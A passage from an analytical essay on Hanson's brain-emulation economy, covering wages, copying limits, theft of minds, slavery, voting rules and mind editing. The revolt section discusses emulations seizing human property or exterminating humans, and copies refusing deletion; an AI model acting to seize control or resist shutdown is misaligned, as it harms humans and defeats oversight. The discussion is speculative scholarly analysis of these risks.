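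Scarcity of this kind would raise the running cost c, which includes power, cooling and space. In the worked example, a rise from $1 to $2 an hour reduces the sustainable workforce from 2,500 to 625 times its initial size. The wage doubles, but the emulations are no better off, because the owners of land and energy collect the difference. Physical limits could therefore stop the economy from growing and still leave its workers at subsistence.

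### Limits on copying

A legal limit on the number of emulations could keep the wage above c. If a government allowed only 100 times the initial workforce, the wage would be $5. Each permit to run an emulation would then be worth $4 an hour, or about $35,000 a year, to whoever held it. Anyone running an illegal copy would gain the same amount. Hanson agreed in the Gizmodo interview that minimum-wage laws could raise wages. But at a minimum of $5, employers would hire only the same 100-fold workforce, and office work could move to a place without the law. A cap would also have to be enforced everywhere the work could be done.

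Clans could also hold back copies for their own benefit. In the 1994 essay, Hanson expected some families of copies to centralise decisions about copying so they could control prices, much as a software company does. In the worked example, a clan with no competitors would earn the most by stopping at 625 times the initial workforce (last column of the table). It would charge $2, twice the running cost, and run a quarter as many copies as there would be in a competitive market.

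Competition between even a few clans removes most of this premium. If two equal clans each choose how many copies to make, taking the other's number as given, the standard economic model gives a wage of $1.33. With ten clans, the wage is $1.05. A thousand clans could agree to keep the wage at $2, but any clan that doubled its copies would almost double its profit while lowering the wage by only a tenth of a cent. The agreement would therefore need a way to detect and punish cheating.

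The wage a single clan can charge depends largely on how easily employers can do without its work. If the exponent in the wage formula were −0.9 instead of −0.5, the clan would charge ten times the running cost. High wages could therefore last in small trades where only one clan has the training and employers can't easily do without the work. They are much less likely in large trades, where the reward for training a rival is greater.

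### Demand for particular people

Some customers want a particular person or a human being, not just a job done well. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) shows that even a mild preference of this kind could keep labour's share of income high. Suppose that K units of machine-made goods and L units of human services give a consumer satisfaction of

10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

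Machine-made goods can provide at most ten units of satisfaction and human services at most one. But if the supply of machine-made goods (K) grows without limit while the supply of human services (L) stays fixed, an additional unit of K becomes almost worthless, and nearly all spending eventually goes to human services.

This scarcity depends on each person being only one worker, which is not true of emulations. If fans accept an emulated singer as the real one, a million copies can sing at once. The scarcity remains only where people insist on a biological human or a single copy, as they might for a spouse, or where the singer's clan limits the number of performances.

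Forethought doubts that the effect would be large even without emulations. Arts, entertainment and recreation account for 1.1 per cent of the US economy, and wages in that sector for less than 0.6 per cent. Other goods that would stay scarce, such as land and historical artefacts, would compete for the same spending. Human services also take up the customer's time, and customers would give up more by spending an hour at a concert as the alternatives improved.

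Hanson's growth model allows for jobs that only humans can do. If those jobs kept an exponent of 0.05, output would double every 27 months instead of 18, and human wages would rise with output. Biological humans would gain much more from this than emulations would.

### A guaranteed income and free copying

A government might try to prevent poverty by paying every emulation enough to live on. According to *Superintelligence 17*, a reading group's summary of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that if new minds draw on a common pool when they are created, their number will probably grow until resources run out. Biological populations would eventually do the same, but software can reproduce far faster.

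Suppose the population doubles every day while output doubles every month. In 30 days the population grows by a factor of 2^30, or about a billion, while output only doubles. A guarantee that started at 1 per cent of output would cost more than the whole of output within a week. If it started at a millionth of output, it would last about three weeks. Halving the payment would extend it by roughly one day.

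Factories could not build enough hardware in a month to run a billion times as many workers at full speed, but claimants would not have to run at full speed to receive a payment per head. A billion copies at a millionth of human speed would need only as much hardware as a thousand at human speed. If the government instead divided a fixed share of output among all claimants, the fund would stay solvent, but each payment would shrink by almost half every day.

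The result changes if the law requires whoever makes a copy to give it an endowment of e dollars. Someone with wealth W can then make at most W/e copies, and the endowed population cannot grow faster than the wealth available to fund the endowments. The law would also have to forbid makers from borrowing the money in the copy's name, because a copy that starts in debt has no real endowment.

Endowments to cover a copy's running costs would be cheap while the economy grew quickly. If the economy doubled every month and capital grew as fast, a fund equal to about six weeks of costs would earn enough to pay them indefinitely. At a return of 5 per cent a year, the fund would have to equal 20 years of costs. If growth stopped, a copy with only the smaller fund could pay for about six more weeks of hardware.

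An endowment rule would not raise the market wage, since endowed copies would still compete for work, but it would give them something to live on if the work stopped paying. Over many generations, selection could still lead makers who spent all their wealth on copies to outnumber the rest. A guarantee limited to biological humans avoids the problem of free copying. Their number would hardly change in a year, so the same payment would take a smaller share of growing output each month, provided the government kept its promise.

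### Poverty and collapse

Low wages do not by themselves make an economy collapse, in the sense that output falls a long way and does not soon recover. In the worked example, output grows 50-fold while wages fall to subsistence. But workers who spend everything on hardware have little margin for bad luck. If the running cost rose by 10 per cent, 17 per cent of the workforce would have to stop, and output would fall by about 9 per cent.

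Debt could make such a shock worse. Suppose a copy borrows $1,000 for its hardware and earns $450 a year, just enough to cover interest and the expected fall in the hardware's value. A new design then halves the price of hardware, and the copy's wage falls to $225. The copy still owes $1,000, but its hardware is worth only $500. A lender with many such loans could lose half its money and stop financing new copies. Orders for hardware would drop, and its price would fall further.

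This chain of failures depends on how people pay for copies. In Hanson's growth model, machine workers can either repay their own debts or be owned directly by investors. An owner who has not borrowed loses money when hardware gets cheaper but has no loan to default on. A clan could also protect itself from default by buying hardware with its savings, or by promising lenders a share of wages instead of a fixed payment.

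Hardware production could also swing between shortage and glut. Suppose factories take a week to deliver and builders all respond to today's high rents without knowing what the others have ordered. If together they order more than twice the shortfall, the resulting surplus is larger than the original shortage, and if they then overreact to the surplus by the same proportion, each swing is bigger than the last. Better forecasts or forward contracts would dampen the swings. Hanson expects a business cycle of about a week, but his rule for estimating its length doesn't predict how severe the slumps would be.

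Concentration makes large physical losses more likely. Hanson describes most emulations living in a few cities, where a failure of cooling or power could stop a large part of the world's workforce at once. If a disaster destroyed one of five equal cities, the other four could replace the lost output in about ten days, as long as they could still make everything they needed. If the lost city had the only factories for an essential component, hardware production everywhere would stop until someone built new ones, and copies stored elsewhere would have no hardware to run on.

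## Whether property and political order would hold

Biological humans, retired emulations and employers in Hanson's economy all depend on secure ownership. The humans live on their investments, and the retirees live on savings that may have to last while others experience centuries of subjective time. Employers will pay to train workers only if nobody can steal those workers.

In one sentence of the book, Hanson grants that retirees and humans "might seem easy targets" for theft, but thinks that the institutions the strong use to keep peace among themselves may protect the weak too, as they do today. Powerful clans and firms need courts, contracts and ownership records to deal with one another. If they let someone seize a pensioner's shares, their own become less safe, so they leave the pensioner alone.

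This works only if the strong and the weak live under the same law, if slow owners can notice a loss and contest it, and if seizing their property costs more than it brings in. Hanson doesn't treat it as a guarantee, and writes that a collapse or a big revolution could kill both humans and retirees.

### Whether the law must be shared

Powerful groups have often kept reliable law for themselves and denied it to others. Courts in the American South protected slaveholders' property and let them sue one another over contracts, mortgages and wills. The same courts enforced slavery, and enslaved people generally could not sue at all.

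A separate law for one group is easiest to run when the groups are easy to tell apart. Emulations and biological humans are very easy to tell apart, and no emulation will ever become a biological human. Retired emulations are in a better position than humans because workers will eventually join them. Hanson expects minds to become inflexible with experience, so every working emulation has to retire within a few subjective centuries. A worker with a hundred subjective years left will retire in about five weeks of calendar time, so if workers could take retirees' savings, it would soon lose its own.

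In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson argues that emulations would need property rights anyway, to stop copies of other people from robbing or enslaving them. He thinks that once the system exists, applying it among copies of the same person would take little extra effort. Extending it to humans might also take little effort, but that doesn't give the strong a reason to do it.

Humans would be safer if they held their wealth in the same funds as the clans, and if clans had made loans secured by the humans' shares. Cancelling those shares would then cause losses for emulations too. Humans who owned separate assets, such as the land under the cities, would be easier to expropriate.

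### Owners who think slowly

An emulation running at a thousand times human speed experiences 2.7 years in one calendar day. Lawyers at that speed could spend three subjective years arguing a case and win it in 26 calendar hours. An emulation that has retired to a thousandth of human speed and sleeps for eight subjective hours wakes up 333 calendar days later, when typical workers have lived through another 900 years.

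Slow owners would therefore have to hire fast agents. At the $1-an-hour wage in the earlier example, hiring a lawyer to check an account for one subjective hour each calendar day would cost $365 a year, but a dishonest manager would have 2.7 subjective years between checks. An hour's check every subjective day would cost $365,000 a year, or $36.50 per owner if ten thousand owners shared the lawyer. Retirees could also rely on younger members of their clans, who remember being the same person. Most humans would have no clan, because few people would be copied in large numbers.

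An agent could ruin a slow client without stealing anything. An economy that doubles every month grows by only 0.83 per cent per subjective year at the typical speed. Suppose a fund manager charges 1 per cent of assets a year, an ordinary fee today, but counts in subjective years. In one calendar year the investments grow about 4,000-fold, but the manager collects the fee a thousand times, leaving the client with 18 per cent of the original sum. A small wealth tax charged per subjective year would have the same effect, so humans would need contracts and tax laws that set rates per calendar year.

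### What a seizure would gain and cost

If humans own a share h of the world's wealth and emulations seize that share, the emulations' wealth is multiplied by 1/(1 − h). But investors would stop building while they waited to see whose property would be seized next, and in an economy that grows this fast, even a short delay loses a lot of wealth. If wealth doubles every month, the seizure leaves emulations richer only if it delays growth by less than −log₂(1 − h) months.

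| Human share of wealth | Emulations' wealth multiplied by | Longest delay at which seizure pays | The same delay in subjective years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 11 hours | 1.2 |
| 5% | 1.05 | 2 days | 6 |
| 50% | 2 | 1 month | 83 |
| 90% | 10 | 3.3 months | 277 |

Humans are in most danger at the start, when they own nearly everything. Bryan Caplan, an economist and a colleague of Hanson's, points out that humans in Hanson's scenario hold most of the wealth, are vastly outnumbered and contribute nothing to production except their capital. If the human share of wealth falls slowly, as Hanson expects, emulations would be tempted to seize it for much of the era.

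This calculation treats emulations as one group, but a real seizure would have leaders, who might keep the proceeds and leave everyone else to bear the disruption. That makes an attempt more likely than the table suggests. On the other hand, the leaders would have to divide what they took without fighting among themselves.

### Theft of minds

Stealing a trained mind can yield more than stealing a car, because the thief can copy the mind and put as many copies to work as the thief's hardware can run. The victim risks torture and forced work, and Hanson adds that the victim's secrets could be exposed.

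Stealing minds would harm the market because a stolen copy comes already trained. The clan that paid for the training needs its own copies to earn more than they cost to run, by $10,000 each in the earlier example of a job with a thousand workers. A thief has no training to repay, so he can undercut the clan. If this happened often, nobody would pay to train the next worker.

Large clans would be the most exposed to theft. If a clan keeps a million copies in separate places, and thieves have a one-in-ten-million chance each year of stealing any given copy, the chance of at least one theft is about 10 per cent a year. If the chance per copy is one in a million, the yearly risk rises to 63 per cent. These figures assume that thefts are independent, but a flaw in the copies' shared software could expose them all at once.

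Hanson believes that well-designed computers can be secure against theft, which Caplan disputes. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson cites systems that limit what each component can do and operating system kernels that engineers can prove secure. Such a proof covers only what the engineers have modelled, and it wouldn't stop an employee with lawful access from selling a copy of an emulation.

A thief would also need the stolen mind to cooperate. Hanson expects emulations to agree to occasional tests in simulations they can't tell from reality, so a stolen copy that woke up somewhere strange might suspect a test and stay loyal. But a thief could simulate an ordinary day at the office to keep the copy from suspecting anything.

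Some emulations would let anyone copy them, so a thief would gain nothing by stealing them. If stealing other emulations became routine, employers would rely more on these freely copied workers, and trades that need expensive training would suffer most. Such an economy would be poorer but might still function.

Theft of hardware is a more general danger. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that emulation would be comparatively safe if owners can enforce property rights in computing time, and more likely to destabilise relations between states if computing time is easy to steal. Stolen computing time is valuable because a thief can use it to run workers who help steal more. A group that started with a millionth of the world's hardware and doubled its holdings every day by breaking into other machines would control all of the hardware in 20 days. Defenders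 running at the same speed could respond, but they would have to find the flaw before the attackers used it again.

Eckersley and Sandberg's policy advice also depends on whether the computers that run emulations can be kept secure. They think publishing the technology would make it safer if they can, but that openness may be more dangerous if insecurity is deep and unavoidable. They tentatively favour openness. They also think emulation would be safer if it arrived early, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual.

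### Forced labour

In Hanson's account, emulations work for wages and clans can own property. Caplan (2016) thinks that a large majority would effectively be slaves "with little human personality". He argues as follows:

1. Most people will not see emulations as human, so their legal systems won't either.
2. Humans will initially decide which brains to copy and what circumstances the copies wake up in, so they will be able to choose slavery.
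3. Apart from morality and law, the only selfish reason not to enslave workers is that owners don't know how much each worker can do.
4. Copying solves this problem. An owner can give a few dozen copies life-or-death incentives, see what they achieve, and threaten all the others with pain if they achieve less.
5. Owners will pick docile people to copy, as farmers breed docile animals, so there is little reason to fear an organised rebellion.

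Caplan adds that docile slaves are more profitable. He expects people to treat emulations much as they treat video game characters. He doubts that emulations would be conscious, so he considers this a great outcome, with humans rich and safe.

Hanson replies in *The Future of Slavery* that complete control backed by pain suits simple work, such as rowing a galley or picking cotton. Owners more often gave slaves some discretion and let them keep part of what they earned when a job needed judgement or attentiveness. Most emulation jobs would be complex, and Hanson thinks ordinary debt would motivate workers at least as well as slavery. He adds that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots. Caplan cites Soviet nuclear scientists as a counterexample, but Hanson reports in *Caplan Debate Status* that Caplan accepts that Soviet and Nazi slaves normally produced little.

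The historical evidence is weaker than Hanson suggests. He puts slaves at about 10 per cent of the population in both the Roman Empire and the American South, and *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (Hansen, 2016) objects that some statements in his review are wrong. The figure for the South is far too low. The 1860 census counted about four million slaves among some twelve million people in the slaveholding states. Hanson also says that slave populations usually shrank without new captives, because raising a child took too long to repay the cost. That limit would not apply to emulations, because they could be copied.

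Hanson's better argument is that low wages would leave little profit for a slave owner to take. If the wage equals the running cost, someone who owns both worker and hardware earns no more than someone who rents hardware to a free worker. But Hanson only expects wages to fall below about four times the running cost. At four times, an owner who paid only the running cost would keep three quarters of the wage, at least until competition from other slave owners lowered wages.

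Supervision is also a problem for Caplan's argument. In a comment on his post, Peter McCluskey estimates that a human owner who inspected the work once a day would see a typical worker every three or four years of the worker's subjective time, about as often as the owners of sailing ships saw crews on the longest voyages. The fastest managers would work for something like millennia of subjective time between inspections. McCluskey doubts that such a company could compete with one that gave its managers more discretion. Human owners could use emulations as overseers, but overseers need initiative, which Caplan expects owners to select against.

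Hanson also argues from how the era begins. The first scans destroy the brain, so anyone scanned either volunteers, expecting decent treatment, or is killed against their will. He expects the first people scanned to be highly paid volunteers in a world that forbids slavery. This makes mass slavery unlikely at the start, but it could still arise later. Hanson concedes that if slavery became legal, copies of a single enslaved worker could fill a whole sector.

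### Revolt

If emulations are docile, Caplan expects humans to stay in charge of politics and business and to own everything. If they are psychologically human, he expects them to "do terrible things" to the first biological humans they meet. Emulations would go through many generations in one human lifetime, so even a small risk of conflict in each generation would add up. They would also develop their own identity and social life, which Caplan thinks would raise the risk over time.

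A generation of 30 subjective years takes 11 calendar days at the typical speed, so a two-year era contains about 67 generations. If each has a 1 per cent chance of a violent break with humans, the chance of at least one is 49 per cent. To keep that chance below 5 per cent, the risk per generation would need to be under 0.08 per cent. This assumes that every generation faces the same independent risk. A long peace could instead lower the risk by making respect for human property a habit.

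After Hanson and Caplan debated at the Soho Forum in October 2016, Caplan reported that Hanson saw a 30 per cent chance of emulations exterminating mankind within a year of their creation. Hanson commented that he had meant at most 30 per cent. Even as an upper limit, that is high for someone whose baseline scenario has humans living in comfortable retirement.

Legal rights might reduce the risk. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that giving AI systems the right to own property and make contracts would lower their incentive to fight humans, because a system that can earn and trade has something to lose in a conflict. In one respect, this argument should apply even better to emulations than to other AI, since emulations would have human wants and already understand money and courts.

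In Hanson's economy, however, emulated workers near subsistence would own very little, so they would have less to lose if property rights collapsed. Humans would have almost nothing to trade except the use of their capital, which a successful revolt would give the emulations anyway. Property rights would therefore do most to prevent a revolt early in the transition, while emulations still needed human labour to build and repair their hardware.

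### Terms agreed before copying

Hanson relies more on consent than on force or docility to explain why order would hold. He expects an emulation to agree to the terms of a copy's life before the copy is made, including what resources the copy starts with and that its life will end when it can no longer pay to keep running. The copy would remember agreeing, and Hanson thinks this would make most emulations accept their place.

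The weak point is that copying changes a person's circumstances. Before the split, the plumber in Hanson's example can look forward to a free afternoon, but afterwards 999 of the thousand copies have to work instead, and some might regret the bargain.

In *FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment* (2015), a piece of fiction, the hero lets others run copies of him on set terms, which forbid torture and unreasonable debt and require contact with the outside world. Each copy keeps its side of the bargain partly because whoever runs it could slow it down or delete it. Each also wants at least one copy to survive indefinitely, and a long record of kept promises makes that easier. This second reason applies only to a copy that cares what happens to the others.

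Even if short-lived copies rarely refused to end, there would be many refusals. Suppose a billion such copies are running at any moment, each for one subjective hour, which takes 3.6 seconds at the typical speed of a thousand times human speed. If one in a million refuses to end, there are 24 million refusals a day. Hanson's option of slow retirement would accommodate them cheaply, because 24 million retirees running at a thousandth of human speed cost no more than 24 typical workers.

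Refusals by large groups would be more dangerous. Copies of one person in the same situation would tend to reach the same conclusion, so thousands of members of a clan with an excellent record could still refuse together the first time they were given an unfamiliar kind of job.

### Regulation during the transition

Biological humans would decide the legal status of the first emulations, because nobody else could vote. The bioethicist James Hughes wants them to use that power. His 2004 book *Citizen Cyborg* described the economy in Hanson's 1994 essay as a "dismal, elitist utopia". Hanson and Hughes argued by email in 2006, and the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* published the exchange as *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007).

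Hughes argued for redistribution, a basic income, controls on copying and strong action to slow the transition. He also suggested limiting the working week to 50 hours and a law reserving 30 per cent of an emulation's processing for its own unpaid pursuits. Hanson denied that he opposed regulation, and explained in *Disagreement Case Study* that his lightly regulated case was only a baseline.

Hanson pressed Hughes to say who the poor would be. If a clan has a million members with $1,000 each, and a biological human has $100,000, the human is a hundred times richer than each member, but the clan is ten thousand times richer than the human. A tax that moves money from rich to poor could therefore go in either direction. Hanson leaned towards counting copies separately, because they diverge quickly. Hughes said he did not need to settle the question to favour a roughly equal society.

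They came closer to agreement on enforcement. Hanson imagined that an emulation costs $1 a year to run, that the legal minimum wage is $100 a year, and that a businessman needs 10,000 workers. Hiring them legally would cost him $1 million a year. Running 10,000 copies of himself would cost $10,000, plus the cost of hiding the computers, and the copies would be unlikely to complain. To deter him, the fine would have to exceed $99 million if inspectors caught only 1 per cent of such businesses each year, or about $2 million if they caught half.

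Catching half of the violations of the wage law would require inspecting every computer that could run an emulation efficiently, or estimating accurately how many workers each product needs. It would also require a worldwide authority, to prevent zones where the law did not apply. Hughes agreed that a worldwide authority would be needed. He hoped that better information technology would make enforcement cheaper, and that voters could then decide how much surveillance they would accept. Hanson doubted that regulation could raise wages to more than ten times their unregulated level.

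Neither dealt with the speed of lawmaking. A bill that took a year to pass would come into force when Hanson's era was half over or already finished. Humans would need to make most of the rules before the transition, including those that protected their own investments. After that, emulation police and judges would do most of the enforcement, since only they could act fast enough.

### Voting when people can be copied

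Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute asked readers of the forum LessWrong, in a post titled *Ideas wanted*, for suggestions on whether democracy could survive in a world of copied minds and how much of it should survive.

If each copy had one vote, anyone could create voters by making copies. A clan could outvote an electorate of 100 million by making slightly more than 100 million copies of a loyal member. If each copy needed one subjective minute to vote, running them all would take about 1.7 million hours and, at $1 an hour, cost about $1.7 million. Parties spend far more than that on an American presidential campaign.

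Hanson suggests weighting votes by speed. An emulation that split its hardware among a thousand copies would then gain no voting power, because each copy would run at a thousandth of the speed and have a thousandth of the vote. But speed costs money, so whoever paid for more hardware would get more votes. Hanson also says the system would need intrusive monitoring to check how fast each mind ran, over a long enough period to stop people renting extra speed on election day.

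Who governs depends almost entirely on the choice of rule. The table assumes 8 billion biological humans, 10 billion emulations working at a thousand times human speed, and 10 billion retirees running at a thousandth of human speed. All the emulations come from a thousand originals.

| Voting rule | Biological humans | Working emulations | Retired emulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per person or copy | 29% | 36% | 36% |
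| Votes weighted by speed | 0.08% | 99.9% | 0.0001% |
| One vote per original person | almost 100% | share the clans' 1,000 votes | share the clans' 1,000 votes |

Weighting votes by speed takes nearly all political power from humans and retirees, the two groups whose property is most at risk. Allowing one vote per original instead leaves billions of workers with almost no say, which would give them a reason to ignore or overthrow the government.

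Hughes suggested a legislature with two chambers, one representing personalities and the other representing bodies. If both had to approve each law, humans could use their majority in the first to block the confiscation of their property. The second would still need protection against manufactured voters, perhaps by weighting its votes by speed. Elections would also have to suit voters who run at very different speeds. A four-year term would last 4,000 subjective years for a typical emulation, but if the term were shortened to four of those subjective years, biological humans would have to vote every 35 hours.

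## Whether emulations would remain human-like minds

Hanson's forecasts about loyalty, consent and retirement hold only while emulations think and feel roughly as people do.

Emulations could move away from today's people in four ways:

- Employers could choose whom to copy and leave the chosen minds unaltered.
- Trainers could educate copies of one person differently and keep the results that work best.
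- Engineers could edit the model of the brain.
- Engineers could split minds into parts, or join several minds into one.

### Selection and training

Selection alone could be severe. Sotala and Valpola (2012) point out in *Coalescing Minds* that a worker who accepts unlimited copying and is 0.1 per cent better than the next best in the field could end up with millions of times as many copies.

If a thousand people out of eight billion supply nearly all emulations, and productivity follows a bell curve, those thousand are more than five standard deviations above average. A trait with a correlation of 0.3 with productivity would then average about 1.6 standard deviations above the human mean, so the typical emulation would have more of it than about 95 per cent of people. Bell curves are unreliable so far from the middle, but the typical emulation would clearly be an unusual person, though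 still a person. Hanson says the best analogy for emulations is the few hundred most productive people alive today, and psychologists could study such people before anyone scanned them.

Training could change copies further. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, imagines trainers who teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, test them all, start the next round from the best and delete the rest. At a thousand times human speed, a year's course takes under nine hours. If each round raised productivity by 1 per cent, 70 rounds would double it in less than a month. But those rounds would also age the worker by 70 subjective years, and Hanson expects minds to lose flexibility with experience. Trainers might do better to start each round from a young copy and reuse only the methods.

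### Minds taken apart

Selection and training leave the design of the brain alone. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, describes a scenario in which that design disappears. He calls it "The Mindless Outsourcers", and it runs as follows:

1. Some people become emulations and make many copies of themselves.
2. Researchers learn to isolate single mental abilities, or modules, and connect them to modules from other minds, perhaps after some training.
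3. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners and so earn more. Most modules come to follow one of a few standards, and some specialise in translating between them.
4. Emulations stop maintaining abilities they can rent. They buy arithmetic from one supplier and eloquence from another, and eventually pay a third to make their personal decisions.
5. Some emulations prefer to keep whole minds, much as hobbyists grow their own vegetables. They cost more to run, and cheaper competitors gradually displace them.

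The result could be a rich and technologically advanced society that Bostrom describes as, in a sense, uninhabited, because no module or network of modules in it would be conscious.

People leave arithmetic to calculators but can't save anything by removing the part of the brain that does sums, whereas an emulation might. Suppose a whole mind costs $1 an hour to run, and one ability takes up a tenth of the hardware but is used only a twentieth of the time. Renting that ability when needed costs an average of half a cent an hour instead of ten cents. An emulation without it then runs for 90.5 cents an hour plus the cost of connecting to the supplier. If the connection costs less than 9.5 cents, the emulation can work for less than $1. In an economy where wages only just cover the cost of hardware, whole minds can then no longer pay for their hardware.

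The scenario therefore depends on the premise that the most efficient unit of mental work is smaller than a human mind, or built differently. Bostrom doubts this premise because a mathematics module might work well only with the language module it developed with, and both might have to fit the module that makes decisions. Standardising modules might then be almost unworkable, and the best unit might be about as large as a human mind. But he sees no compelling reason to be confident that the best unit is that large either. Human minds may be the best design only for biological brains, which cannot copy their parts or exchange signals quickly with other brains. He offers the scenario as a possibility, to undermine the belief that evolution can be trusted to produce good results.

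### Minds joined together

Easy communication between brains could also make minds larger than one person more efficient than separate minds. Sotala and Valpola note that 200 to 250 million nerve fibres connect the two halves of a human brain. After surgeons cut these fibres, each half appears to have its own knowledge, preferences and attention. Sotala and Valpola propose doing the reverse with two brains. Enough connections between them, probably millions at least, should produce one stream of conscious thought that can draw on the knowledge of both.

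For biological people, they suggest an exocortex, an artificial extension of the brain that could be linked to other people's. The proposal makes three assumptions:

- All areas of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, use variations of one method of processing information.
- Researchers already understand fairly well how the cortex directs attention.
- The cortex can move knowledge from one area to another.

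In the theory of attention that Sotala and Valpola rely on, each area of the cortex has several possible interpretations of its input, and signals from neighbouring areas influence which one it settles on, so the areas come to represent the same object or event. An exocortex with enough connections could also influence this process, and so take part in the same thoughts. But the brain and the exocortex would first have to learn what each other's signals mean, which Sotala and Valpola expect to take months or even years.

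Emulations would avoid having to build millions of tiny connectors. If Albert and Bob run on the same computer, linking a neuron in Albert's brain to one in Bob's may be no different in principle from linking two of Albert's. Learning to use the links would still take subjective time, but little calendar time.

Joining two people's brains may be harder than the comparison with a divided brain suggests, because the two halves of one brain develop together, while Albert's and Bob's brains have never exchanged a signal. Sotala and Valpola admit that nobody knows what kind of merger would leave the resulting mind sane. Recent copies of one person would be easier to merge, because engineers could match the brains cell by cell. Merging such copies would be enough to change Hanson's economy. The thousand copies of his plumber together work 2,000 hours a day, about a full-time working year. If they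 could merge instead of ending, one plumber would gain a year's experience every day.

Other mergers would have larger benefits and larger risks. An economist merged with a physicist might notice connections that neither would have thought to look for. But each would lose all privacy, and an enemy could design a flawed mind to merge with a rival group. It is also unclear whether memories and skills can be transferred between minds without also transferring values. If they can, many minds might eventually share nearly the same memories and differ mainly in their goals.

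Easier communication would not necessarily lead minds to merge, because it would also make it easier for separate minds to trade. Sotala and Valpola describe a standard interface through which two strangers could exchange images and abstract ideas directly. If they can get most of the benefit that way and then disconnect, a permanent merger adds little except risk. Separate minds can also catch each other's mistakes. Distance would keep some of them apart in any case. Light takes about 17 milliseconds to travel 5,000 kilometres, which is 17 subjective seconds for a typical emulation, far too long a delay for parts of a single mind to think together.

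### Why brains may be hard to edit

Hanson expects whole minds to last mainly because of how evolution built them. In *How Does Brain Code Differ?* on Overcoming Bias, he compares the brain with ordinary software. A programmer with plenty of memory can open a blank file, write a new component and keep its links to the rest of the system few and simple. Evolution could add abilities only by growing more brain, which takes energy and space, or by finding ways to make existing circuits do more. Over a very long time, this produced what Hanson calls a "big tangled package", well integrated but hard to divide into parts that work alone.

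He adds that people reason through an unfamiliar problem one step at a time, and that the whole brain contributes to each step. If so, few abilities are idle 95 per cent of the time, contrary to the assumption in the outsourcing example. Removing one would save hardware but make every step of thought a little worse. Hanson expects ordinary software to take over narrow tasks that change quickly, and brains to keep broad tasks that depend on many other tasks.

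Rafal Smigrodzki disputed this comparison with software on the Extropy mailing list. He argued that brains are modular, and that they organise themselves from a few principles that future scientists will understand. He cited devices that use a few hundred electrodes to bypass large parts of the nervous system and move a limb. In *Critical take on The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) replied that this one example doesn't show that the brain is more modular than most software. He compared editing a brain to working out a general financial system from dozens of old programs without their source code.

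The limb example is weak evidence for Smigrodzki's view because it concerns signals leaving the brain. It doesn't show that anyone could extract the ability to plan or to understand speech. Brain injuries are also limited evidence. Sotala and Valpola note that damage to one area can destroy an adult's colour vision, which shows that colour vision needs that area, but not that the area could produce it by itself. Smigrodzki's point about self-organisation might help someone grow a new artificial mind, but it is less useful for dividing an adult one.

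Small changes to a mind can also make it less valuable at work. In *Chace on Age of Em* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson observes that a person on recreational drugs is a very good copy of the same person sober, yet much less valuable in most jobs. He is discussing imperfect emulations, but the point applies equally to careless edits and supports his assumption that early changes would be small.

### Trying edits without understanding them

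Under Shulman's method, engineers could modify emulations without first working out how the brain's parts interact. They could alter an emulation to imitate the effects of a drug, an operation or a genetic change, then test it. Shulman expects most alterations to leave the copy impaired or mentally ill and a few to make it more productive. If the subjects accept deletion, the engineers can delete the impaired copies and duplicate the more productive ones. Salamon also expects such trials, even though she agrees that the brain looks like badly tangled code.

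If an emulation costs $1 per subjective hour to run, testing an altered copy for a subjective week costs $168 and takes about ten minutes of clock time at the typical speed. If one edit in a million raises productivity by 1 per cent, a million trials would cost $168 million and have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one such edit. An improved copy saves about a cent per subjective hour of work, so a million such copies could recover the cost of the trials in 17 hours of clock time.

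Identifying the good edit would cost more than producing it. If a worker's scores vary by 10 per cent from week to week, one test cannot distinguish a 1 per cent gain from luck. Averaging about 2,500 tests would reduce the typical error to 0.2 per cent. If a first round eliminates 99 per cent of the edits as plainly harmful, testing the remaining 10,000 this thoroughly would cost $4.2 billion. The same million workers could repay that in 18 days. Copies that start in identical states would probably vary less, which would make the tests cheaper.

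The reward for editing an emulation could be large. A reader of Overcoming Bias imagines an edit that cuts an emulation's processing needs by 10 per cent, licensed for 5 per cent of its wages. The edited worker could accept 95 cents an hour, pay the fee and still cover its costs, while unedited rivals need $1, so it could take over an industry. Yet the edit might leave the worker's personality unchanged, so an edit's economic importance is a poor guide to how much it changes the mind.

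Slow harm is harder to detect. A week-long test would miss an edit that causes madness after ten years, and a ten-year test would take nearly four days of real time and cost about $88,000 per copy. But an employer who uses a copy for one hour has little reason to care how it would fare after a week, so risky edits would probably spread first among short-lived copies, which make up most of the population Hanson describes.

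Trial and error works best when a single change helps by itself. Fitting one person's language module into another person's mind might need several changes at once, each useless without the others. The table covers a hypothetical case in which engineers have a thousand options for each change, only one of which is right, and test each combination for a subjective week.

| Changes needed together | Combinations | Cost of testing them all |
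|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | $168,000 |
| 2 | 1 million | $168 million |
| 3 | 1 billion | $168 billion |
| 4 | 1 trillion | $168 trillion |

Some understanding of the brain would shorten the search, as would a route on which every small step is useful, like the one breeders took from wolves to lapdogs. The brain's tangled structure therefore makes it unlikely that blind search would soon divide minds into modules, but it does much less to keep human temperament from changing.

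### How much change the description could survive

Supply and demand would apply to some workers very unlike humans. A reader's comment on Overcoming Bias argues that economics should describe even extraterrestrials, but that nobody should expect them to form couples or take leisure. The forecasts in Hanson's book would therefore fail one at a time, as emulations lost the traits that each forecast relies on.

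Suppressing sexual desire would be a modest edit. Hanson suggests it, perhaps with a switch that the emulation controls, because sex takes time and attention and emulations reproduce by copying. On Slate Star Codex, Alexander expects it almost as soon as the era begins, since a high enough dose of the antidepressant Paxil can already do it. The edit would undermine Hanson's forecasts about romance and lovers who are copied together. Most of his other forecasts would still hold, because these emulations would still want friends, respect and a future, and some people already live without sexual desire.

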